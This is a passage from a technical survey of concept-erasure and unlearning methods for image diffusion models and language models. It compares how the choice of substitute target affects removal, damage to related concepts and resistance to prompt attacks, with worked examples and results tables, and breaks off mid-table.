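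$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0 s_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_j W_0 p_j p_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_j p_j p_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The bracketed term on the left pairs every input with the output it should produce. The inverse on the right corrects for overlap between the inputs. Without it, the output for an embedding that resembles several others would include part of each of their outputs.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists span the embedding space. To guarantee this, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues add one preservation term along each axis of the space. These terms also limit how much the matrix changes overall.

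The replacement target appears in the formula only as s_i, so the formula also works for other targets. For an artist, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues use "art" as the target. For nudity they use the empty prompt, which reduced the number of images flagged as nude by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

On the ten object classes used to test ESD, UCE lowered recognition of the removed class to 2.6% on average, compared with 13% for ESD-u. Even recognition of churches, the hardest class for ESD-u, fell to 8.4%. UCE also raised recognition of the other classes by 1.6 points, even without a list of concepts to preserve, while ESD-u lowered it. The two methods differ in how they change the weights and which layers they change, so this comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the target.

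UCE can remove many concepts in one calculation. In a test with 1,000 artists, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues removed some and preserved the rest. Image quality held up with 100 artists removed, but with 500 removed the FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4. Removing more artists also left fewer to preserve, which may explain part of the decline in quality.

### How the swap moves a neighbouring concept

A small constructed example shows where UCE's collateral damage comes from. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions and that W₀ is the identity matrix, so originally each embedding is its own output. There are three concepts:

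- the removed concept, c = (1, 0);
- a preserved concept, p = (0.6, 0.8);
- a neighbour that is on neither list, n = (0.8, 0.6).

The neighbour is a mixture of the other two: n = 0.35c + 0.75p.

Leave out the axis terms for now. With two independent inputs in two dimensions, UCE can satisfy both requirements exactly, so Wc = s and Wp = p. Multiplication by a matrix preserves mixtures, so the neighbour's new output must be

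$$Wn = 0.35\,Wc + 0.75\,Wp = 0.35\,s + 0.75\,p$$

Subtracting the old output, 0.35c + 0.75p, from the new one leaves a shift of 0.35(s − c), so the neighbour moves in the same direction as the removed concept and 35% as far.

| Substitute s | Distance from c to s | New output for n | Distance n moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | (0.45, 0.95) | 0.49 |
| (0.9, 0.44) | 0.45 | (0.77, 0.75) | 0.16 |

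In this example, damage to the neighbour is proportional to the distance between the removed concept and its substitute. Zhang and colleagues derive the general result for removing a single concept. Every other embedding's output shifts along the line from the removed concept's old output to the substitute's. The size of this shift, as a fraction of the removed concept's own shift, depends on how much the embedding overlaps with the removed concept. The choice of substitute doesn't change this fraction.

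A smaller shift isn't necessarily better. The second substitute is so close to c that the removed concept might still appear in the picture, and a shift in a layer's output does not translate directly into a visible change. Experiments with real images are needed to show which substitute does the least damage.

The axis terms turn the exact solution into a compromise. In the example, if they have the same weight as the other terms, c moves only 45% of the way to its substitute. The neighbour moves by 28% of the full swap, and p, which was supposed to stay put, moves by 16%.

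### Double projections

Zhang and colleagues object to this compromise. UCE finds the best overall fit, as a regression line does, and a regression line need not pass through any particular point. Their method, double projections, makes preservation an exact requirement. The change to the weights must be zero for every embedding on the preserve list, and the method then fits the swap as well as it can within that limit. For one removed concept, the change is

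$$\Delta W = W_0(s - c)\,\frac{u^{\top}}{\|u\|^2}$$

where u is the part of c at right angles to all the preserved embeddings. A preserved embedding has no overlap with u, so its output stays the same.

This is the second of the two projections. The first builds a substitute from several "safe" concepts, but has no effect in the main object tests, where each removed object has a single named substitute.

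In the two-dimensional example, the double projections method gives the same matrix as UCE without the axis terms. It leaves p unchanged but still moves n by 0.35(s − c), because n isn't on the preserve list. Adding n to the list would rule out any edit, since p and n span the plane and no part of c is at right angles to both. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits. For long preserve lists, the method can protect only the main directions.

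Zhang and colleagues removed the ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with both methods. UCE did much worse on two objects, "cassette player" and "golf ball", because its published code edits only the last token of a name. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" gives something like "golf sphere", which the model still draws as a golf ball. The table therefore also gives averages without those two objects, calculated from the individual results.

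| Average result | UCE | Double projections |
|---|---|---|
| Removed object still recognised, all ten | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Removed object still recognised, without the two | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Drop for other objects, all ten | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Drop for other objects, without the two | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |

Both methods used the same substitutes, so none of the gain comes from the target. Most of the improvement in removal comes from UCE's handling of two-word names. The reduction in collateral damage mostly remains without those two objects, so the exact constraint is the likelier explanation for it. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues had UCE edit every token of a name. Its damage to other objects fell from 20.8 points to 16.2, still far more than the 3.3 points for double projections. (They label these figures "golf ball", but the numbers match their main results for "cassette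 player".)

On FLUX, a newer image model, the classifier still recognised the removed object in 23.9% of images after UCE and 1.0% after double projections. Recognition of other objects fell by 2.2 points after UCE and 0.6 points after double projections. The gap was smaller for artists' styles in Stable Diffusion, where UCE left 14.5% of the removed style and double projections left 11.7%, by the paper's measure.

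Some damage remains even with an exact constraint, because the text encoder adds information about a word's position and mixes in the surrounding words. "Church" in the middle of a prompt therefore has a slightly different embedding from the one on the preserve list. Zhang and colleagues edited FLUX at the embedding layer, which comes before this mixing, and they credit this for the better preservation on that model.

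Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, start from the same swap but rotate the weight matrix instead of adding to it. They had noticed that halving the weights in the cross-attention layers hardly affected the model's pictures of cats, but a small rotation clearly changed what it generated. A rotation keeps the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, which they found important for image quality. Exact swaps conflict with one another when many concepts are removed at once, so the method uses a looser objective for whole groups of removed concepts and substitutes.

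### CARE and edits without a named substitute

CARE, the method of Upman and colleagues, is also meant to protect related concepts, but it has no named substitute. It edits the value vectors in the cross-attention layers while the model generates an image, and leaves the weights unchanged.

CARE builds on AdaVD, which takes the removed concept's value vector t and subtracts from each token's value vector its component along t. A gate limits the subtraction to tokens that resemble the removed concept. The trouble is that t also contains features the concept shares with others. Snoopy's vector, for instance, may include features common to all cartoon characters. CARE therefore replaces t with a different direction:

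$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep, where M is six by default. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that point in directions important to those concepts. A large γ (gamma) recovers AdaVD, and a smaller γ protects the concepts more. With γ at 0.1, the protection was so strong that Bruce Lee's CLIP score stayed at 30.0, close to the unedited model's.

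With the vectors from the UCE example, suppose t = c, p is the only concept to keep, and the gate is fully open. AdaVD turns c into (0, 0) and reduces p to (0, 0.8). With γ close to zero, CARE leaves p unchanged and turns c into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6p. So CARE does, in a sense, replace the removed concept with whatever that concept had in common with the kept ones.

The two methods differ only in the direction of the subtraction, so CARE's gain over AdaVD doesn't come from choosing a better substitute. When Upman and colleagues removed Bruce Lee, the images' match to his name fell to 18.4 with CARE, compared with 20.7 with AdaVD. CARE also changed Tom Cruise's images less, with an FID of 5.9 instead of 13.1 (here FID measures how far a kept concept's images have shifted). But when Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were removed together, CARE left more of Mickey than AdaVD did, with a match score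 of 22.6 compared with 19.9.

Upman and colleagues' full results also cast some doubt on how well CARE protects related characters. After they removed Snoopy alone, SpongeBob's FID was slightly better with CARE than with AdaVD (7.4 against 8.6). But CARE lowered the match between SpongeBob's images and the name "SpongeBob" from 27.3 to 22.7, about half as much as it lowered the match for Snoopy. AdaVD left SpongeBob's match almost unchanged.

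Papers often call the concepts in CARE's list "anchors", a word that others use for substitutes, but the two serve different purposes. In *TEA* (2026), a method that adjusts the text encoder, anchor prompts only mark which side of a boundary is safe. The first set of anchors for removing nudity mentioned dresses, robes and swimwear. A second set just deleted the unwanted word, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". With all other settings the same, the removal remained effective even though the second set named no clothing as a replacement.

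## Which substitute concept does least damage

The two-dimensional example suggested that a substitute close to the removed concept should disturb neighbouring concepts least, but might leave the removed concept visible in the generated images. Bui and colleagues tested both possibilities on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in the experiment where they changed only the replacement target.

### The seven-target experiment

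The experiment used 25 objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, divided into five groups. Each group has one concept to remove and four related concepts. The English springer is grouped with the Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and Border collie. The garbage truck is with other large vehicles, the French horn with other wind instruments, the church with other buildings, and the cassette player with other equipment.

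Two concepts count as related here if a classifier tends to confuse them. When the original model generated 500 images of English springers, the classifier's top ten predictions included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 of them and "Border collie" for 39.

Bui and colleagues then removed the main concept of each group seven times, with a different target each time. They measured how well each edited model could still draw all 25 concepts, using 500 images per concept. The results depended on the type of target:

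- A synonym did the least damage, but it was also the worst at removing the concept.
- A close relative preserved the other concepts best among the targets that worked, and this held in all five groups. Examples are "Clumber spaniel" for the springer and "moving van" for the garbage truck.
- The broader category, such as "dog", still harmed the relatives, and removal was slightly weaker. With "truck" as the target, recognition of garbage trucks apparently fell by 83 percentage points, which would leave about 16%.
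- Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

The result for broader categories is awkward, because they are the usual choice of substitute.

Whatever the target, most of the damage stayed within the removed concept's own group. Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity with the empty prompt hardly affected the 25 objects, apart from the two that the model already drew badly. Removing one concept could also harm a second more than removing the second harmed the first, so a simple similarity score, which is the same in both directions, can't fully predict the damage.

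*AdvAnchor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated runs with identical settings can differ noticeably, so a small difference between two edited models may be noise. But Bui and colleagues saw the same patterns in five groups and again in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Zhao and colleagues also compared target words ranging from the closest type to the least similar, averaging three runs for each, and found that more similar words generally preserved more.

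A near substitute may also make the removal look less complete than it is. If the edited model draws a perfect Clumber spaniel when prompted for "English springer", the classifier may still include "English springer" in its top five predictions.

### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Choosing a close relative by hand is feasible for one dog breed but not for hundreds of concepts. Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for the substitute during training. In the same notation as before, with c_t as the substitute:

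$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{c_e}\, \max_{c_t} \Big[\, \underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2}_{L_1} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2}_{L_2} \,\Big]$$

The inner maximisation chooses the substitute, and the outer minimisation trains the copy with it.

Maximising L₁ favours a substitute that differs from what the copy currently draws for the removed concept, which discourages synonyms because their L₁ is small. Maximising L₂ favours the concept that training has disturbed most so far. This is usually a closely related concept, because damage is local. The minimisation then moves what the copy draws for the removed concept's name towards the substitute and repairs the damage to the substitute.

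Some invented numbers show how the two terms work together, with λ = 1:

| Candidate for "English springer" | L₁ | L₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "springer spaniel" (a synonym) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| "Clumber spaniel" | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| "golf ball" | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The Clumber spaniel wins because it scores fairly well on both terms. With slightly different numbers the golf ball would win, since the most different concept available scores best on L₁ alone. At the start of training, L₂ is zero for every candidate because the copy and the original are still identical. The search stays near the removed concept partly because it only covers the 100 words whose embeddings are closest to that concept's.

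In practice, AGE learns a weight for each of the 100 candidates and uses their weighted mixture as the substitute. A temperature setting keeps most of the weight on a few words. Before each model update, AGE adjusts the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss. When Bui and colleagues removed nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

The main test used ten easily recognised ImageNet objects, removing five at once and keeping the other five, in each of four different splits. The table gives the share of images in which the removed object was missing from the classifier's top five guesses (ESR-5) and the share in which a kept object was among them (PSR-5).

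| Method | Removed objects not recognised (ESR-5) | Kept objects recognised (PSR-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

After unlearning with AGE, the model generates the kept objects almost as well as it did before. AGE removes the target concept slightly less effectively than most other methods, but more effectively than ESD.

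However, these methods differ in many ways besides the target. The most useful comparison is between AGE and AP, an earlier method from the same group, because *AEGIS* describes AGE as AP's way of preserving concepts plus an adaptive choice of target. The 16-point gap between them is therefore a better guide to what the target contributes than the 40-point gap between AGE and ESD. AGE's lead over ESD also shrank on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where AGE kept 83.4% and ESD 75.5%.

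### How near is too near

AGE needs a list of words to search, and the choice of list turned out to matter a great deal. Bui and colleagues removed five objects at once with each of four lists:

| List of candidate substitutes | Removed objects not recognised | Kept objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 labels | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Word pieces known to the text encoder | 85.0% | 87.6% |
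| Look-alikes suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

Everything else in the method stayed the same. For "church", ChatGPT's suggestions led to substitutes such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the edited model kept generating churches. With ImageNet's labels, the search started with related concepts and gradually moved to less related ones, and the edits removed the objects far more thoroughly.

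ImageNet's labels may have an unfair advantage because the test objects come from the same list. The L₂ term protects whatever the search selects, so if a kept object is among the candidates, training can protect it directly. The test will then overstate how well the method preserves unlisted concepts. Preservation was nine points worse when the candidates were common English words.

The same dependence appeared when Bui and colleagues removed all 25 objects from the first experiment at once and tested 75 others. With common English words, AGE kept 73.9% of the other objects, barely more than ESD's 72.1%. With ImageNet's labels, it kept 91.8%, but the classifier still recognised the removed objects in 34% of images, compared with 22% after ESD. UCE destroyed almost everything, including the objects it should have kept.

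### Sibling concepts

*Beyond Fixed Anchors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a good near substitute more precisely, as a sibling of the removed concept that shares its parent category but has clearly different defining features. "Dog" is a sibling of "cat", since both are pets but are easy to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues reached this idea partly through causal tracing, a way of finding which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour. They copied an edited model's cross-attention weights into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much the removed concept faded from the images. For corgis and celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the effect. For broad concepts such as "dog", and for artists' styles, the effect was spread over many layers. They take this as evidence that no single target can suit every concept. But the tracing doesn't identify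 which substitute to use, and differences in how concepts are stored are weak evidence that siblings are best.

Testing several targets directly is more informative. The numbers below are CLIP scores, which measure how closely the edited model's images match the removed concept, so a lower score means more thorough removal.

| Type of target | Removing "cat" | Removing "Pikachu" |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category | pet: 28.6 | animated creature: 23.9 |
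| Narrower or more specific | Siamese: 28.3 | yellow creature: 28.8 |
| Sibling | dog: 21.0 | Mario: 22.3 |
| Look-alike | lynx: 27.6 | yellow plush: 27.1 |
| Unrelated | sky: 28.1 | sky: 21.0 |
| Unrelated | car: 28.5 | car: 21.7 |

Only "dog" worked as a substitute for "cat", but several targets worked for Pikachu, and "sky" and "car" did slightly better than the sibling. Siblings look like a safe choice, though not always the best one. The test used a single word for most types, so it supports few further conclusions. However, "a close relative" is too loose a rule for choosing a substitute, because a lynx is a close relative of a cat and was almost useless as one.

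Zhang and colleagues' method, SELECT, finds a sibling in about four seconds:

1. A language model lists siblings of the removed concept.
2. BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, measures how strongly each candidate suggests words associated with the removed concept. The method prefers a weak association, because otherwise the surrounding words in a prompt could bring the concept back.
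3. Another score measures how natural a prompt sounds after the swap. It divides the perplexity of the original prompt (how surprising a language model finds it) by the perplexity of the new one, and the highest score wins.

For "car", the second step gave "train" a score of 0.27 and "truck" 1.34, relative to 1 for "car" itself. Scoring "truck" as more car-like than "car" suggests that the measure is rough, though it correctly identifies "truck" as a poor substitute.

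Averaged over ten concepts, such as cats, bananas and the Eiffel Tower, SELECT did better than either fixed target:

| Target | Removed concept recognised | Its synonyms recognised | Neighbours recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 97.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| Empty prompt | 32.5% | 50.4% | 91.9% |
| Fixed general concept | 27.1% | 49.8% | 88.4% |
| SELECT's sibling | 3.6% | 25.6% | 95.5% |

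The comparison tests more than the choice of target, because SELECT also adds the unused siblings to the list of concepts to preserve. That addition probably explains part of the good result for neighbours. A poor result for "bird" is also not visible in the averages. Recognition of its neighbours fell to 82.9%, compared with 97.4% when the empty prompt was the target.

SELECT's substitute for nudity was "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". Zhang and colleagues compared it with "a person wearing clothes" using two editing methods, SPEED and MACE. The original model produced 647 exposed body parts in the test images. Editing with "a person wearing clothes" reduced that to 75 with SPEED and 80 with MACE, and the gardener reduced it to 15 and 33. But in this test the more specific substitute did more damage to general image quality, raising the FID from 25.8 to 31.6 with SPEED and from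 9.2 to 14.3 with MACE.

### Substitutes without a name

A substitute can be a whole sentence. Zhao and colleagues tried sentences as targets and found that the best ones described features the removed concept shares with a substitute, but left out the features that define the removed concept. This led them to develop AdvAnchor, which constructs such a target directly as an embedding.

AdvAnchor starts from the removed concept's embedding e and adds a learned change a. It adjusts a to make the original model's predictions for e + a and e as different as possible:

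$$\min_a \;\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(e + a),\; \epsilon_\theta(e)\big)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two predictions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search stops when the similarity reaches 0 or after 30 attempts, and the copy then trains towards the prediction for e + a. A second version subtracts the unconditional prediction from both predictions before comparing them, so it compares only what each embedding adds to the image.

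The table gives recognition rates after removing nine artists' styles and nine objects, one at a time. The rate should be low for removed concepts and high for kept ones.

| Method | Removed styles | Kept styles | Removed objects | Kept objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2% | 99.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| ESD | 2.8% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 81.0% |
| Concept Ablation | 20.9% | 94.2% | 16.8% | 82.5% |
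| AdvAnchor, first version | 4.2% | 94.1% | 3.1% | 85.7% |
| AdvAnchor, second version | 10.2% | 95.8% | 18.3% | 82.9% |

The first version seems better overall. AdvAnchor also has a term that keeps the unconditional prediction fixed, so the results may not be due to the target alone.

The approach is most useful for concepts with no obvious sibling. Zhao and colleagues removed six kinds of unsafe content, including hate, violence and self-harm. A classifier still found the unsafe content in 4% of images on average after AdvAnchor, compared with 54% after ESD and 64% after Concept Ablation.

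The target that Zhao and colleagues describe as close to the removed concept is close only in its embedding. Their loss has no term that limits the size of the change a, and the resulting pictures are very different. For styles, the FID between the edited model's images and the original ones was 417 with the first version, compared with 310 for ESD and 241 for Concept Ablation. Poor image quality could account for some of that distance. Two sensible noise predictions for the same noisy picture should be mostly the same, so a prediction at right angles to the correct one may not correspond to a picture of anything. The second version partly avoids this problem, which may be why it removes less and preserves styles better.

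*GRACE* (2026) takes its target from the rest of the prompt. Let e_c be the embedding of the whole prompt and e_s the embedding of the removed concept, both scaled to length 1. GRACE subtracts the part of the prompt that points in the concept's direction:

$$\tilde e_{\text{safe}} = e_c - (e_c^{\top} e_s)\, e_s$$

It then rescales the result to length 1 and trains the model to produce images that match it. If e_c = (0.8, 0.6) and e_s = (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1). For a prompt asking for a naked woman on a beach, the target should keep the woman and the beach without anyone having to name a replacement. But if the prompt consists only of the concept's name, the remainder is zero and the target has no content.

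*AutoAnchor* (2026) also automates the choice, using the model's cross-attention as a stand-in for the geometry of its concepts.

### The case for a distant target

*AEGIS* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues argue that if the target lies too close to the centre of the removed concept's cluster of meanings, the model can't fully lose the concept. For nudity, the cluster includes "sexual" and "erotic", the words for which ESD changed the predictions much less. Someone searching for a prompt that brings nudity back can use any part of the cluster that the removal missed.

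Their method finds its learned embedding, c′, by minimising the distance between the original model's prediction for c′ and two other predictions, namely those of the original and the edited model for the removed concept:

$$\min_{c'} \;\; \|\epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_\theta(c_e)\|^2$$

ESD's formula, with c′ in place of the removed concept's name, then gives a target that lies a step away from the centre of the cluster. (An appendix to *AEGIS* describes c′ itself as far from the centre, but the minimisation brings it closer. It is the target that ends up far away.)

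Li and colleagues tested the edited models with UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that searches for prompts that recover the removed concept. Their test included AGE, so it is one of the few that compare near and distant targets directly. The last column gives each edited model's FID on ordinary prompts after nudity removal. The original model's FID was 16.7.

| Method | Nudity recovered | Van Gogh recovered | Church recovered | FID (nudity) |
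|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73% | 36% | 60% | 18.2 |
| AGE | 90% | 72% | 62% | 16.8 |
| AEGIS | 8% | 12% | 6% | 17.4 |

AGE did almost no general damage, but the attack usually succeeded against it. It was much easier to attack than ESD for nudity and Van Gogh, with little difference for churches.

AEGIS also trains against attack prompts, so the table again compares whole methods. But Li and colleagues also tested the target separately. When they put their target into ESD and changed nothing else, the attack's success rate fell from 76% to 26%. In AdvUnlearn, an earlier method that already trains against attack prompts, it fell from 65% to 6%. Removing the target from AEGIS raised the success rate from 8% to 52%, while the FID hardly changed (17.4 with the target, 17.5 without). This is good evidence that the target affects how easily an attacker can recover the concept.

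Li and colleagues measured preservation with the FID and the CLIP score on ordinary prompts, most of which have nothing to do with the removed concept, so their result isn't evidence that a distant target spares neighbouring concepts. They did not check whether the model could still draw a monastery after losing churches, which is where Bui and colleagues found the damage. Bui and colleagues did not attack their 35 edited models. The two papers' findings can both be right because they measure different things.

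One test by Bui and colleagues suggests that AGE preserves more of the surrounding meanings than ESD does, including some that belong to the concept it is supposed to remove. They removed objects by name, then prompted the models with synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". The classifier still recognised the removed object in 38% of images after AGE, compared with 18% after ESD. For synonyms of the kept objects, it recognised the object in 90% of images after AGE and 63% after ESD.

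Whether it matters more to prevent recovery of the removed concept or to preserve related ones depends on the request. If the removed concept is a spaniel breed, hardly anyone will try hard to recover it, and losing the other spaniels would be a nuisance, so a near substitute makes sense. People will try hard to recover nudity, so a distant substitute seems worth some damage to related concepts such as swimwear. The field lacks an experiment that changes only the substitute and measures both recovery under attack and damage to related concepts.

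### When the substitute is a real person

For a celebrity, the most closely related concept is another celebrity. SELECT instructs the language model to choose someone of the same gender and profession, and suggests Tom Hanks or Brad Pitt as substitutes for Leonardo DiCaprio. Zhang and colleagues removed a large group of celebrities this way and kept another group. The substitutes they list are real people, and Lupita Nyong'o appears more than a dozen times.

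| Editing method | Target | Removed celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | "a person" | 24.2% | 89.3% |
| SPEED | another celebrity | 12.7% | 88.7% |
| MACE | "a person" | 2.5% | 79.0% |
| MACE | another celebrity | 2.5% | 77.2% |

Another celebrity halved the leakage with SPEED. With MACE it achieved nothing, and preservation was slightly worse.

These figures measure only how often the removed person appears, so they miss the harm that the swap can do to someone else. If the swap works as intended, a request for one actor produces a recognisable picture of another, in whatever scene the user described. In a harmless portrait, this is only confusing. If the prompt describes a crime or a sexual act, the edit shifts the harm from the removed actor, who may have asked for protection, to another actor who had not asked for it.

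Zhang and colleagues list Idris Elba and Whoopi Goldberg both as people to remove and as substitutes for others. The target comes from the original model, which can still draw them, so their faces could return under other people's names. Some names, including Tom Hanks and Morgan Freeman, are on both the list to remove and the list to keep, which makes the recognition rates harder to interpret.

Living artists raise the same issue, since the style closest to one illustrator's may well be another illustrator's. SELECT avoids this by mapping artists to movements such as Cubism and Op Art. AGE has no such safeguard. To remove the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, Bui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 100 similar artistic concepts and searched that list for a substitute. A developer who did the same would need to delete any artists' names from the list before searching it.

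Little seems to be lost by using a generic substitute. With MACE, "art" removed the artists' styles nearly as well as SELECT's art movements did, with a CLIP score of 22.5 compared with 22.0, and preserved other artists slightly better. Substituting "a person" will probably reproduce the model's demographic skews, but it doesn't replace one particular person's face with another's. For people, a generic substitute looks like the better default, even where a named one would remove the original a little more thoroughly.

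## Random labels, noise and objectives with no set output

A developer who can't find a good substitute can train the model towards a random target, or train it away from the old output without specifying a replacement. Researchers first tried both approaches on image classifiers, then on image generators and language models.

### Random labels in a ten-class classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes. Suppose a developer wants a classifier trained on it to stop recognising airplanes. Random relabelling gives each of the 5,000 airplane photographs in the training set a label drawn at random from the ten classes, then continues training the classifier on those pairs.

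The new labels have nothing to do with the photographs. Unless the model memorises them one by one, the best it can do is spread its bets. If it gives class k the probability p_k, its average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log p_k \;=\; \log 10 + \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$$

where U is the uniform distribution. The loss is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 0.1. A prediction with 0.91 on "ship" and 0.01 on each of the others costs 4.15. Random labels therefore amount to a uniform target. (If the draw leaves out the true label, the best prediction is one ninth for each of the other classes and zero for "airplane".)

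A model retrained without airplanes has had no such training in caution. Given an airplane over the sea, it might put 0.8 on "ship". Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, argue that a retrained model generally concentrates its probability on a few similar classes. It is still less sure of itself than the original. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, measured this with the entropy of the prediction,

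$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero for a certain prediction and log 10 for a uniform one. Retraining without airplanes raised the entropy of the model's predictions for airplane photographs.

The mismatch is worse when the forget set is a few examples rather than a whole class. A model retrained without one black cat out of a million will still call it a cat. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Foster and colleagues removed a point from deep inside its class. Retraining hardly moved the boundary between the classes, while training on a false label wrecked the classifier. They also describe two earlier methods that choose the false label more carefully. One relabels each example with the nearest wrong class. The other moves the forget set into an extra class and then deletes that class.

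For whole classes, random labels did better than this might suggest. Jawandhia and colleagues reproduce these CIFAR-10 results from *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023):

| Method | Airplanes recognised | Other training images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Random labels | 10.7% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 0.7% | 99.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.1% | 38.9% |

Random labelling left the model recognising airplanes at close to the chance rate, whereas the retrained model never answered "airplane". SalUn also uses random labels, so its lower recognition rate probably comes from how it chooses which weights to train.

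### SalUn and Selective Amnesia

Fan and colleagues first tried unlearning methods designed for classifiers on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Given the label "airplane", a model retrained without airplanes generated unrelated images, and its images of the other classes were as good as before. Random labelling and gradient ascent degraded images of the other classes, while two gentler methods still generated airplanes.

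SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, limits this damage by freezing most of what doesn't matter for the removed concept. It computes the gradient of the forget loss for every weight and trains only the weights with the largest gradients. For image generators, another prompt takes the place of the random label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c'\neq c_e}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(c') - \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)\,\big\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

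Here c_e is the removed concept and c′ is some other prompt. If c′ is always the same, it is an ordinary substitute concept. If c′ changes from step to step, the prediction for c_e moves towards the average of the predictions for the other prompts, because the average minimises squared error. This average is conceptually similar to the unconditional output.

In 2023, SalUn stopped Stable Diffusion from producing harmful images in nearly 100% of tests and did better than ESD. But SalUn also selects which weights to update based on gradients, and ESD does not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the choice of target.

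Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, borrowed from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. They had first tried to lower the probability of the unwanted images directly, using a variational autoencoder, an older kind of image generator, trained on handwritten digits. The model kept generating zeros after they tried to remove them, and the other digits got worse. A variational autoencoder can compute only a lower bound on an image's probability, and reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the probability.

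Selective Amnesia instead raises the probability of a surrogate, a distribution q of images that the developer picks. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x\mid c_e)\big] \;-\; \lambda\sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c_r)}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x\mid c_r)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to produce the surrogate when prompted with the removed concept's name. The second penalizes changes to important weights more heavily, where F_i measures how strongly the original model's output depends on weight i. The third trains the model on images of the concepts to keep, c_r. The original model generates these images, so the developer doesn't need the original training data.

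If the model learns q perfectly, the average log-probability of real images p of the removed concept changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Training on the surrogate can't make the real images more likely. Heng and Soh argue for using noise because a surrogate further from the real images makes those images less likely. When they used uniformly random pixels as the surrogate, the autoencoder stopped drawing zeros but still drew the other digits.

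The formula covers only removal, though, and leaves out damage to neighbouring concepts. When Bui and colleagues compared named targets, that damage grew as the target got further from the removed concept. Few users who ask for a portrait would want noise, either. With Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh also tried more realistic surrogates, which again means choosing a substitute concept.

### Maximum entropy in language models

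For a language model, the counterpart of a random label is a random next token. Yuan and colleagues train the model towards equal probability for all K tokens in the vocabulary, at each of the T positions in a forget-set example:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U) \;=\; \log K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(P_t)$$

P_t is the model's prediction at position t. Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the average entropy, which gives the method its name. They reason that a freshly initialised network guesses at random and can't leak anything, whereas nobody can predict what a retrained language model would write. They include positions in both the question and the answer, because leaving out the question made performance on the retain set less stable.

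The order of the two distributions determines whether the loss is bounded. Random labels put the uniform distribution first, so the loss grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero. With the model's prediction first, the loss is at most log K, which it reaches when the model is completely certain. For Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, that maximum is about 10.4, so the forget term can't grow large enough to overwhelm everything else.

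In their most realistic test, Yuan and colleagues removed knowledge of 20 real people from Llama-3-8B. The three methods below use the same retain loss, which is ordinary training on 20 other people, but the learning rate and training time varied. "Forget efficacy" is one minus the average of five measures of how much of the true answer remains. TriviaQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Method | Utility on other people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA |
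|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51% |
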